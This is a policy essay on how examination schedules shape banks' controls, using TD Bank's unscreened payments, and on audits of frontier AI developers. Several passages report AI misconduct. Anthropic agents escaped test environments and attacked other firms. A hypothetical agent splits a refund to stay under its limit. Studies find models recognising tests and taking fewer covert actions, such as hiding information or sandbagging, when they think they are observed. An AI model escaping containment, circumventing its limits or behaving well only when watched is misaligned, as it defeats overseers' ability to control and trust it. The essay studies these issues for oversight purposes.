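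### The payments TD Bank never screened

In October 2024, TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, became the first national bank to plead guilty to conspiring to launder money. The bank and its parent company agreed to pay $1.8 billion in penalties, according to the Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A* (2024).

Monitoring software checks payments against a set of rules. One rule might flag any personal account that receives more than $10,000 in five days. Analysts review each alert and report suspicious activity to the government. The software can check only the payments that the bank feeds into it.

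From about 2011, TD Bank set its transaction monitoring software to skip most checks, transfers between accounts at the bank and domestic payments over the ACH network, which carries payroll and bill payments. Between January 1, 2018 and April 12, 2024, the software therefore missed 14.6 billion transactions worth $18.3 trillion, or 92 percent of transactions by number and 74 percent by value. The figures come from the Department of Justice's *Statement Of Facts*, which the bank accepted as accurate. Some of the missed payments carried little risk, but three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through the bank.

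*Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024), issued by the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that enforces anti-money-laundering law, gives more detail. The bank has neither admitted nor denied the parts of the order that go beyond its guilty plea. The order describes validations in 2015 and 2017 that found problems with how staff adjusted and assessed the monitoring rules. The bank accepted some of the advice, but the gap remained. Staff can tune a rule well for the payments it receives even when most payments never reach it.

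An examiner could have exposed the gap by asking how many transactions the bank processed in any given month and how many of them its software screened.

### What examiners and auditors had said

Supervisors had warned the bank many times. In 2013 the OCC and FinCEN fined it $37.5 million for failing to report suspicious activity in a large fraud. That year the OCC also told the bank to write procedures for adding rules as risks changed. In 2018 the OCC traced nearly all the bank's outstanding money-laundering problems to delays in technology projects. In 2020 the bank's internal auditors found that it still had no procedure for adding rules. Outside consultants reported other weaknesses in 2018, 2019 and 2021.

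These warnings mostly concerned how the bank maintained its rules. The bank had recorded the missing payments in a 2017 internal report, which stated that the software did no active monitoring of domestic ACH payments. Later reports wrongly stated that the software covered ACH, when it covered only the small international part. According to FinCEN, nobody had traced which payments reached the software. Internal auditors did not properly test these reports. When they reviewed the bank's risk assessments, they checked that controls existed but not whether staff were using them properly.

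This complicates the prediction about risks that leave no record. An examiner could have found the gap by reading the 2017 report. The record in later editions was current and complete, but false.

TD Bank's monitoring of the payment service Zelle shows how an accurate answer to examiners can mislead. The bank began offering Zelle in April 2017, and in 2020 it added Zelle payments to two rules designed for larger wire transfers. The rules flagged roughly $10,000 moving within five days, but a customer could send at most $10,000 through Zelle in 30 days. The bank expected fewer than ten alerts a month from these rules. At the annual examination in July 2021, its managers accurately told the OCC that they were conducting "scenario based monitoring" of Zelle, but Zelle payments could hardly ever reach the thresholds.

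In the summer of 2023, the bank compared its old software with a planned replacement and learned how much it was missing. Staff presented the gap to executives at least four times by February 2024. According to FinCEN, the bank began to reduce the risk only after one of its regulators learned of the gap.

### Regulatory demands as a test for spending

TD Bank's managers came close to saying that supervisors' demands determined what they worked on. In late 2021 they stopped work on a rule designed for Zelle because it was not "an exposed risk or regulatory need", according to the Department of Justice. They introduced the rule in February 2023, when regulators and prosecutors were already scrutinizing the bank. TD also nearly doubled its anti-money-laundering staff in the six months to May 2024.

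In one project, a demand from the OCC was not enough to get the work done. In 2015 the OCC told the bank to improve its monitoring of high-risk customers. The bank started designing new rules in 2016, then stopped twice, partly because of cost. At the examinations of 2017, 2018 and 2019, managers told the OCC that the rules were in development, but the bank never put them into use. The official accounts contain no sign that the bank did more work on the rules before each examination.

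Cost explains much of the rest. Senior executives expected budgets to stay flat every year. The bank spent less on its US money-laundering controls in fiscal 2021 than in 2018, while its profits rose by about 26 percent. Screening the unscreened payments would have produced many more alerts and required more analysts, so managers might have neglected them under any examination schedule.

Still, the case shows that a large bank can leave most of its activity outside a control for years while examiners, auditors and validators check the part it covers. Something similar could happen with AI in at least four ways.

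### Thirteen versions between two visits

An AI system can change a great deal between examinations. Suppose the invented $4 billion bank builds its refund agent on an outside company's model, which the company updates every six weeks. Over an 18-month (78-week) examination cycle, the agent runs on 13 versions of the model. An examiner who reviews the agent during a short visit sees only one of them in use.

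The bank can change the agent too. If its staff rewrite the agent's instructions every two weeks, the 13 model versions become 39 combinations of model and instructions. A software team can also widen the agent's permissions in an afternoon. If one of the 12 later model versions introduces a fault, and each is equally likely to do so, the fault will exist for an average of 39 weeks before the next examination.

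Many updates will make no practical difference. An examiner can also ask for test results from all 13 versions, even though she can watch only one at work. The bank wouldn't need to repeat a full validation each time. It could fully validate the first version and run a day of tests on each of the 12 later ones. If a full validation takes 15 working days, as in the earlier example, this would take 27 days, compared with 195 for fully validating all 13.

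*Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, a 2026 opinion article in American Banker, argues that suppliers update the most advanced models continuously and that validating them before use is "nearly impossible". This doesn't make testing pointless. A bank can't validate a version that doesn't exist yet, but it can repeat its tests after each change if the supplier announces the change or lets the bank choose when to accept it.

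Michael Hsu, acting head of the OCC from 2021 to early 2025, described some suitable methods in an essay for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025). Some leading institutions run a regularly updated set of tests on AI systems already in use to track error rates and gradual changes in behavior. Some also run a second model alongside the first and compare their answers. JPMorgan's validators skipped a comparison of this kind in 2012.

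The updates are known to be frequent, but the claim that banks test them less carefully when no examination is near is only an inference. A loss that investigators traced to an untested update would be much stronger evidence. TD Bank's launch of Zelle is a partial parallel. Zelle changed what customers could do, and the bank took almost six years to add a rule designed for it.

### Systems missing from the inventory

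On May 5, 2026, Community Bank, a regional bank in Pennsylvania, discovered that someone had used an unauthorized AI application to process customer data, including names, Social Security numbers and dates of birth. A filing by its parent company, CB Financial Services (2026), describes the incident as internal. *A bank breaks its silence on its shadow-AI breach* (Pape, 2026) reports that an employee had uploaded the data, and that the bank said it had reached the application's supplier before a model could train on the data.

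The parent company reported the incident to investors on May 11 under a rule on material cybersecurity incidents. The law firm WSGR says this was the first such report to result from unauthorized use of AI. The company judged the incident material because of the amount and sensitivity of the data, although it expected no material effect on its finances.

A bank's AI inventory cannot include a tool that only one employee knows about, so an examiner who reviews the inventory sees the systems that the bank already controls best. Most banks have a policy against unapproved tools, according to an American Banker opinion article on the questions that the April 2026 guidance left open. The article argues that a bank also needs evidence that staff follow the policy, and that the search for unlisted tools should include browser extensions and personal accounts.

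A bank can end up using AI that no employee chose. WSGR warns that a supplier can add AI to existing software through a routine update, and that the supplier's security certificate may not cover the new feature. At the invented bank, the program that stores loan documents might begin summarizing them after an update. The bank's staff would not add this feature to the list because they had not bought an AI system.

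Customers and outsiders can also connect AI to a bank's systems. Hale (2026) reported in October that US banks had detected unvetted AI agents accessing customer accounts. Even a careful inventory of a bank's own AI would not include an agent that belongs to somebody else.

Hsu's essay suggests another reason for gaps. Banks usually have separate procedures for models, software and outside services, and a chatbot has features of all three. An AI coding tool, for example, may fall under the rules for software and suppliers but not those for models. Each department can reasonably think another is responsible. Hsu warns against forcing AI into whichever category seems close enough, and against applying all three sets of procedures without addressing what is new about AI.

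AI systems missing from a bank's inventory can still leave records elsewhere. Network logs may show connections to a public chatbot, and invoices may show subscriptions. An examiner could compare both with the inventory, just as comparing processed payments with screened ones would have exposed the unscreened payments at TD Bank. Neither source is complete, because an employee can use a free tool on a personal phone.

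The leak at Community Bank is documented, but the public accounts don't establish how common such use of AI is, or whether the bank overlooked it because examiners were focused on other risks. An employee in a hurry is a simpler explanation for the upload itself. Examinations are more relevant to why the bank's controls didn't block it.

### Failures that a file does not show

A validator can report honestly and still miss a rare failure. Suppose the refund agent processes 2,000 cases a day and mishandles one in 10,000, or about one every five working days. A validator who tests 500 cases has only a 5 percent chance of seeing a failure. Even if all 500 pass, the validator can't rule out a failure rate of up to about 0.6 percent, or 12 failures a day, at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

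A larger test would reduce this problem only if it included the circumstances that trigger the failure. Crosman (2026) reported in *Anthropic's model breakout another wake-up call for banks* that the AI company Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its agents escaped from isolated test environments and attacked other companies' systems. The incidents did not happen at a bank, but banks rent models from companies like Anthropic and could therefore encounter failures that neither the bank nor the developer has seen in testing.

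An agent can also cause harm without making an obvious error. *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems* (Galletti, 2026) points out that an agent may take an unexpected step toward its assigned goal and create a weakness that staff find hard to notice at the time. To clear a backlog, the refund agent might split a $900 refund into two $450 payments, each below its $500 limit. The log would show two ordinary refunds, so an examiner would find the pattern only if she grouped payments by customer.

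Connecting several agents makes their combined behavior harder to judge from separate files. If five agents each handle 99 percent of cases correctly, their errors are independent and no agent corrects another's mistake, the whole chain gets about 95 percent right. That is about five times the error rate of a single agent, and separate validation reports wouldn't show the increase. American Banker's article cites a much larger effect from the AI company Galileo, in which one compromised agent corrupted 87 percent of later decisions within four hours. The article doesn't describe the test, so the figure is a poor guide to what would happen at a bank.

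Human review is a common safeguard, but the log shows the same approval whether or not the reviewer read the case carefully. An employee who approves 2,000 of an AI agent's decisions in an eight-hour day has about 14 seconds for each.

TD Bank had this problem without any AI. In 2020 the officer responsible for its US money-laundering controls regularly received reports that identified companies in one of the criminal networks as extreme outliers. She told investigators that she had not read them carefully because she assumed other executives were receiving them too, but she was the only recipient. According to FinCEN, her only comment was to ask for the report quarterly instead of monthly.

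A bank can test its reviewers by slipping known errors into their work. If an employee approves 15 of 20 faulty refunds, the bank learns far more about its reviews than it would from a year of signed approvals. The test also creates a record that an examiner can use. The claim that reviewers of banks' AI agents approve by habit is still an inference from cases like TD Bank's and from the number of decisions one person can realistically check.

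### One fault at many banks

Examiners can assess every bank correctly and still underestimate the risk to the banks as a group. Suppose ten banks each use an AI fraud detector with a 2 percent chance of a serious failure in a given year. If the detectors fail independently, the chance that at least five fail in the same year is less than one in a million. If all ten use the same model and it fails everywhere at once, that chance rises to 2 percent. The examiner at each bank would report a 2 percent risk in both cases.

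Hsu says banks rely heavily on outside companies for general-purpose models and specialized tools such as fraud detection. He compares the scale of this reliance to their dependence on cloud computing. Some of it is indirect. For example, two banks may buy from different software companies that both rent the same model.

Small banks may have little choice of software supplier. Patel's *A bank filed an SEC report over an AI chatbot*, a newsletter from an AI supplier, cites an analysis by the consulting firm CCG Catalyst that three companies provide the core software at more than 70 percent of US deposit-taking institutions. Core software keeps customers' accounts and processes their transactions. The figure doesn't measure dependence on AI models, but any of the three companies could deliver the same AI feature to many banks in a single update.

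A large shared supplier can usually afford better security and testing than a small bank, and one repair can reach all its customers. Ten banks might be safer overall sharing one excellent model than using ten mediocre ones, even though a failure would be more widespread.

Supervisors need information from many banks at once to measure the danger. They could combine the lists of suppliers in banks' inventories, examine the suppliers directly or use horizontal reviews, which the Federal Reserve is cutting back. Frequent updates are a problem for supplier examinations too. The OCC's longest examination cycle for companies that serve banks is 48 months. In that time, a supplier that updates its model every six weeks would release about 35 versions, with perhaps one interim review.

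Banks have been observed to rely on outside models, but it is an inference that examining banks one at a time leads them to underrate the risk they share by using the same models. A bank's managers often cannot see which models other banks use, so they might underrate this risk even without examinations.

### How far the predictions hold for AI

The evidence for the three predictions is uneven, and almost none of it on AI compares the same bank before and after an examination.

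| Prediction | TD Bank | Banks' AI, 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Work peaks before an examination | Not observed; one project stayed unfinished through three annual examinations | Inferred from studies of other bank activities |
| Effort follows findings | Observed after regulators learned of the gap, but one OCC demand went unmet for years | Inferred; AI questions are too new to compare effort before and after |
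| Risks without records get too little attention | Partly observed; records of the gap existed, but later ones were wrong | Leaks and unlisted systems observed; the role of examinations inferred |

Investigators studied TD Bank because its controls failed. Other banks may have closed similar gaps without an examiner's help, and nobody would have published a statement of facts about those banks.

A better test could start from Wolters Kluwer's *US Banking AI Risk and Governance Index*, a survey of 230 US banking professionals, many of them senior, from the first half of 2026. The company, which sells compliance products to banks, asked in which area of AI risk their bank was least prepared. Procedures for shutting down a model made up 34 percent of the answers, and reporting AI failures to regulators made up 38 percent.

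American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* (2026) adds the two figures together and overstates the result in its headline. A banker who picked one area as the weakest did not necessarily mean that the bank lacked it altogether, since even a well-prepared bank has a weakest area.

The answers are still useful because examiners were asking about shutdown plans by mid-2026. If bankers name shutdown procedures much less often in 2027, but still name subjects examiners don't ask about, that would support the prediction that effort follows examiners' attention. It would not prove it, because a well-publicized AI failure could have the same effect. Dated records of shutdown tests would be better evidence than bankers' opinions.

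Examiners' questions may soon change again. In late November 2026, the FDIC was seeking comments on possible changes to its information-technology examinations, according to ABA Banking Journal. If a change reached some banks before others, researchers could usefully compare the two groups.

### Losses, lawsuits and attackers

The opposite prediction is that banks will attend to these risks even without examiners, because ignoring them is expensive. The evidence for this is strongest on fraud. In Bank Director's *2026 Risk Survey* (2026), 84 percent of the directors and senior executives surveyed named fraud and scams against customers as a leading concern about AI, and 77 percent named attacks on their staff and organization. Only 38 percent named competition from other companies. KPMG (2026) found that 89 percent of the banking leaders it surveyed expected security and fraud prevention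 to be a leading investment over the next year.

Fraud losses show up quickly, so a bank can notice them without an examiner. But examiners inspect cybersecurity closely, so the surveys can't show how much of banks' concern about it comes from fear of attackers and how much from wanting to avoid examination findings.

When customers are harmed, a bank can face lawsuits and other pressure no matter when its next examination is due. Several law firms announced investigations soon after Community Bank disclosed its leak. In some states, customers can claim a fixed sum each without proving that anyone misused their data, according to WSGR. The bank also had to decide quickly whether to tell investors.

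Banks may have to bear more of these costs themselves. American Banker's article reports that insurers have been able to exclude generative AI from standard liability policies since January 1, 2026, and that AI suppliers often cap their liability at 12 months of fees. It also cites a 978 percent increase in US lawsuits related to generative AI between 2021 and 2025. That increase started from a year when few people used the technology, so it is weak evidence of the risk to any one bank. The limits on insurance and suppliers' liability give banks more reason to take care.

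Good controls may also bring in enough revenue to cover their cost. Deloitte's *Banking on trust* (2026) found that banks with stronger AI governance used AI more widely and had stronger revenue growth from it. Deloitte says the study drew on 24 leaders at large, systemically important banks and a further survey of 111 senior staff. The link may exist because successful banks have more money for both AI and controls, and Deloitte sells advice on the subject. But bankers who believe that better governance increases revenue have a commercial reason to manage AI well.

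Many banks have also been cautious about what they use AI for. In March 2026, ABA Banking Journal reported that they favored low-risk uses, such as document review and research, over systems that deal with customers or make decisions alone. This caution limits the harm from a rare failure. Supervision may partly explain it, since regulatory uncertainty was among the difficulties banks mentioned most.

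In Grant Thornton's *Banking insights* (2026), 18 percent of banks were fully confident in their AI governance and controls, while 54 percent were expanding AI across several functions. In Wolf & Company's *Survey Results* (2026), 90 percent had some degree of confidence in how they governed internal and outside AI tools. These results are compatible because the 90 percent includes those with only moderate confidence. Neither confidence figure measures whether a bank has tested its latest model version or searched for unlisted tools. TD Bank's managers might have given confident answers in any year when their reports wrongly stated that the software covered ACH payments.

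These outside pressures are weaker when the loss falls on someone other than the bank. Money laundering harms people outside the bank, while the bank earns fees on the accounts. TD Bank's profits grew while the payments went unscreened. A data leak falls between fraud and money laundering because it harms customers first, and the bank may pay later through lawsuits, but only if somebody discovers the leak.

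These pressures are least likely to reduce the risk from banks' shared dependence on a few AI models. A bank that keeps a second supplier ready pays the whole cost, but other banks share the benefit if that helps payments continue when the main supplier fails. Its owners therefore have good reason to buy enough protection for their own bank, but little reason to pay for the extra protection that would benefit others.

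## Periodic audits of companies that build advanced AI

Banks rent many of their AI models from frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose systems. These companies have never had an examination cycle like the one for banks, but governments are now assembling parts of one. Illinois will require a yearly audit from 2028. California and New York want reports after serious incidents, and a draft federal bill would put government evaluators inside the companies. The White House's SI Force, named after the government's term for AI, gave frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

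Periodic audits of companies that build advanced AI are too new to have produced evidence on how they affect staff's work, but the banking cases can at least suggest which work will get more or less attention.

### The annual audit in Illinois

The closest match to a fixed examination cycle is the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed in July 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it judges whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what it does to prevent one. A catastrophe here means a single incident, such as an AI-assisted biological attack, that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of property damage.

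From January 1, 2028, each of these companies must also hire an independent auditor every year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires this.

The auditor may see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the act. But the company may insist that the auditor read them on its premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. The company sends state officials a redacted copy of the audit report, and the act permits redactions even when officials ask for access. A bank examiner, by contrast, can read any record and usually starts with the working papers from the last examination. If the 2028 auditor of an AI company can't keep notes, the 2029 auditor will have trouble checking whether anything has changed.

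The Illinois act limits the compliance audit to one section, which covers frameworks, reports on new models, summaries of internal risks and false statements. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the audit more broadly, as covering the company's obligations under the act. The duty to report incidents is in a different section, but an auditor could still examine incident reporting indirectly, because the framework has to describe how the company responds to incidents and the company has to follow its framework.

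The act also has no real equivalent of a bank examiner's finding. The auditor reports whether the company "substantially complied", explains any material departures and may recommend improvements, but the company has no deadline for adopting them. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework, and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company just over the revenue threshold, the first penalty is at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. The act does not let officials restrict the use of a faulty model, as the European Central Bank could.

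### What companies report between audits

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), known as SB 53, gives a company 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, allows 72 hours after the company has good reason to believe an incident has occurred. Illinois also allows 72 hours. All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

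New York put its AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises the state's banks. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's alert, points out that the office can write its own rules. The office could require more disclosures, but the act doesn't provide for visits by examiners.

An incident report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. The definition of an incident is also narrow. The theft of a model, or a company's loss of control over one, counts only if it leads to death or injury. If a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, that counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test environment and breaks into another company's systems,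 as Anthropic's agents did in the cases it disclosed. If nobody was hurt and the damage was below $1 billion, the agent's developer would probably have to report it only if the agent had also deceived the developer in this way.

The three states also require large developers to send officials a confidential summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The summary is due every three months by default. A company in California can choose another reasonable schedule itself, while in New York the office must agree to the change.

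These summaries resemble banks' quarterly call reports but will be much harder to compare, because each AI company will describe its assessments in its own words. A company that assesses fewer risks will also have less to summarize.

### Evaluators inside companies, and Europe's files

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two House Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, although most of its measures would take 18 months to start, according to Hashim and colleagues. The evaluators would be something like the resident examiners at the largest banks. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) also lists safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. The sponsors were still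 seeking comments on the text in November, so the evaluators' access to unreleased models, training records and staff could change.

Evaluators who work on site can still fail to ask good questions. The OCC had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan in 2012, but it did not follow up on reports of breached limits. Matching that number at each of the roughly five leading AI companies would take about 325 people. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that with so few companies, government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

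The institute was commenting on a different proposal, for mandatory federal tests before each model release. Under that proposal, evaluators could not block a model, and the company could release it if the evaluators missed their deadline. The requirement's strength would therefore depend on the agency's staffing. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further by requiring companies to get approval before a release.

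The European Union relies more on documents. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For models that could pose the most widespread risks, signatories give the Commission's AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model's risks and tests. They update the report on their most capable models at least every six months unless, for example, a model has not changed. They must also report a serious security breach, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), within five days, even if no one is hurt. Under the AI Act, the Commission can also demand documents and run its own tests on a model.

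### Where the work is likely to go

| Oversight | Banking counterpart | Work likely to get more attention | Work likely to get less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual audit in Illinois | Fixed examination cycle | The framework, release reports and records of approvals | Changes made soon after the auditor leaves |
| Incident reports in the three states | Monitoring between examinations | Incidents that clearly qualify | Near misses below the threshold |
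| Quarterly summaries of internal use | Call reports | Risks the company has already assessed | Risks it has not assessed |
| Evaluators inside companies (draft bill) | Resident examiners | Whatever the evaluators are asking about | Projects they haven't heard of |
| EU code | Model files and notices of changes | The report on each released model | Changes too small to require an update |

The firmest prediction is that models used only inside a company will get less scrutiny than released ones. The state laws require a company to publish a report on a model's risks when it "deploys" the model, which means making it available to others. Suppose a company finishes training a model in February, its engineers use it to write the company's own software from March, and customers get it in September. The public report is due in September. During the six months of internal use, the state might receive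 two confidential summaries, if the company has assessed the risks of using the model internally. Training runs get even less scrutiny, because the state laws don't require a separate report when one starts or ends.

Safety testing will therefore probably rise more before a release than before an audit. If a company has already announced a launch date, its model testers could rush, as JPMorgan's validators did when a risk limit was about to expire.

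The frameworks may also become vaguer. Some banks made trouble for themselves by writing annual validation into their policies, and an AI company's lawyers can prevent this by avoiding specific commitments. A company that promises to test every new version within 14 days is in violation if it takes 15, but it would hardly ever violate a promise to test "regularly". New York's wording makes vagueness a little harder, because a company must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while California and Illinois only require it to describe how it "approaches" them.

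A good auditor could counter some of this. The Illinois General Assembly requires a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority. As with validation at banks, the best sign of influence is a change that followed an objection. An auditor could therefore ask for examples of releases that the company delayed or changed because of a safety test. If there were none in two years, the auditor would have reason to ask why.

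### Whether companies keep their promises now

Much of what the new laws require was already common practice. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills with international rules up to June 2026, finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that matched industry practice became law. The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill. Either company may have thought the audit useful, cheap, or better than a stricter law. If these companies already do the required work, the audit will mostly check it and could shift their efforts only slightly.

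Outsiders can't easily tell how much of it they do. In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation and other advocacy groups told Senate leaders in a letter (ARI 2026) that neither the public nor lawmakers had meaningful insight into whether companies were following "even their own commitments". These groups were campaigning for mandatory audits, but the California and New York legislatures reached a similar, milder conclusion and wrote into their laws that not all developers provided consistent and sufficient information.

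The best-known measurement, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), scored 16 companies on the promises they made to the US government in 2023. On average, the companies earned just over half the available points overall but only 17 percent of those for securing their model weights, where 11 companies scored zero. The study could use only what companies had disclosed, so a company with excellent security but no public account of it would also score zero. The promises were also broader than the frameworks that Illinois auditors will check. The scores are therefore better evidence of missing public records than of broken promises, and the missing records are themselves a reason for audits.

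### When the model recognizes the test

Bank staff may prepare for an examination, but a bank's car-loan score gives the same applicant the same result whether or not an examiner is watching. A modern AI model, however, can sometimes infer from its instructions that it is being tested. If it then behaves better than usual, the company's test results will be too favorable even if everyone at the company is honest.

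In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured how well AI models can tell tests from real use. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts of both kinds from 61 datasets and asked models to identify the tests. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and a group of people scored 0.92. Both found tests easier to spot when the AI was working as an agent than when it was chatting.

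The study did not establish that the models behaved differently as a result. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to showing this. Researchers at OpenAI and the testing organization Apollo Research trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take "covert actions", such as hiding relevant information from its user or deliberately doing badly on a task. Across 26 sets of tests, the share of cases with a covert action fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test. When the researchers altered that reasoning, the model took fewer covert actions if it believed it was being tested and more if it did not. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the model recognizing the tests.

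Both studies used models from 2025. Newer models are more capable in most respects and are probably no worse at spotting tests, though developers can make tests more realistic.

A model's ability to recognize tests could have a large effect on an audit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model misbehaves in 2 percent of its ordinary work, recognizes 80 percent of tests, and behaves perfectly in those. In 1,000 tests it would misbehave about four times, not 20. The company would correctly record a failure rate of 0.4 percent, and the auditor would correctly confirm that the company had run the tests it promised in its framework. Running more tests of the same kind would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be about a fifth of the true rate.

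### Why banking may be a poor guide

The case for audits is stronger in a field that has few records. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes SB 53 as a way out of a dilemma in which governments may lock in bad rules if they act early but may act too late if they wait. The law has companies produce evidence that later rules can draw on. On this view, audits in the first few years are meant to produce that evidence, so the complaint that they favor paperwork misses their purpose.

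The earlier example of the team with 100 hours supports this argument. If the team spends all its time on live monitoring, it prevents $100,000 of losses. Moving ten hours to files adds about $5,000 of losses from weaker monitoring but prevents about $32,000 of other losses. Banks had been writing validation reports for years when critics complained of excessive paperwork. An AI company with thin records may instead benefit from more paperwork, although the largest ones already publish long reports on their models.

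Audits can also create a profession. Illinois requires auditors to have experience employing or contracting people who understand frontier-model safety, and a yearly fee gives firms a reason to train more of them. The field is small for now. By the time *Trust but Verify* came out, one of its writers had joined Anthropic, another had joined the California office that receives the incident reports, and one of its advisers had joined OpenAI.

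AI companies also don't have deposit insurance, which lets a bank's depositors ignore the risks it takes. An AI company's investors and customers therefore have more reason to watch it. Their scrutiny should make audits less necessary for ordinary failures, such as a chatbot that loses customers. It helps little with the disasters that the state laws address, because most of the victims would be outsiders and the damage could exceed what the company can pay.

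Bank examiners can also learn from a long history of losses, and ECB inspectors had exact rules for calculating default rates. The Illinois act refers auditors to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but there is much less agreement about how to test whether a model would evade its developer's control. In the early years, an auditor will mostly compare what a company did with what it said it would do. That is useful, but a company with a weak framework could pass easily.

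Unlike bank examination reports, Illinois audit reports will be public, apart from the redactions. Customers, researchers and rival auditors will be able to compare companies, much as supervisors do in a horizontal review. A company might respond by fixing faults before the report comes out. It might also push its auditor to soften the wording, and the auditor has some reason to agree because it depends on the company for next year's fee.

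### Remedies for work between audits

Four changes could reduce the gap between what auditors see and what companies do the rest of the time: unannounced tests, notices of material changes, continuous access to data, and rotating auditors. They address different problems. Suppose, for example, that a company promises to monitor every AI agent that works on its software. A change to its systems switches off the monitoring for some agents, and someone restores it 28 days later. An inspector who visited during those 28 days would notice.

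| Check | Chance of catching the lapse |
|---|---|
| One announced visit after the repair | Close to zero, unless the auditor reads old logs |
| One unannounced visit on a random day | 8% |
| Twelve unannounced visits on random days | 62% |
| Notice of material changes | High if staff knew about the change and thought it material; otherwise zero |
| A new auditor every year | No better than with the old auditor |
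| Continuous access to monitoring records | High if the records cover all the agents and somebody reads them |

Unannounced visits prevent the kind of response to a known schedule that Zou found in air pollution. They are expensive because they would have to be frequent. Even monthly visits would miss this lapse more than a third of the time. Surprising the staff also does not make a test harder for a model to recognize from its wording.

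Requiring companies to report material changes costs less than auditing them. The three state laws already require a company to publish any material change to its framework within 30 days, but a company can change its monitoring without changing the framework. A rule like the European one on changes to banks' capital models could cover changes to a company's most important safeguards, though it would miss accidental ones. Someone also has to act on the notice. Examiners did not act when Silicon Valley Bank told them about its new deposit assumption.

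Rotation mainly addresses the problem of auditors who have grown too comfortable with a client. Alternating between state and federal bank examiners showed how much the choice of examiner can matter. Illinois lets a company keep the same auditor indefinitely or replace a strict one. It bars the company and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and forbids fees that depend on the audit's result.

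Evidence from another industry suggests that this may not be enough. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid their own. Those auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors then reported more truthfully and the factories polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show what rotation alone would do. Illinois could copy the central fund quite easily, because it already plans to charge these companies for the cost of running the act. Frequent rotation would be harder, because there are so few qualified auditors and each new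 one would need time to learn the company's systems.

Continuous access to data is the most promising of the four options for catching changes between audits, but also the most demanding, because it needs staff to read what arrives. Companies would also worry about leaks of trade secrets, and the data feed would be a target for thieves. Giving the auditor totals instead of the underlying material would avoid some of these problems.

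The totals would have to include work that the monitoring missed, because outside reviews of AI companies' monitoring have found gaps in coverage, like those at TD Bank. If a company's computing records show 50,000 hours of agent work in a month and its monitoring log covers 41,000, the auditor knows that 9,000 hours are missing and can ask which agents did that work. Samples from the log would also help with the problem of models recognizing tests, because they show what a model did in its ordinary work. A model might still behave well only because it had inferred that someone reads the log, but that matters less as long as the log covers everything the model does.
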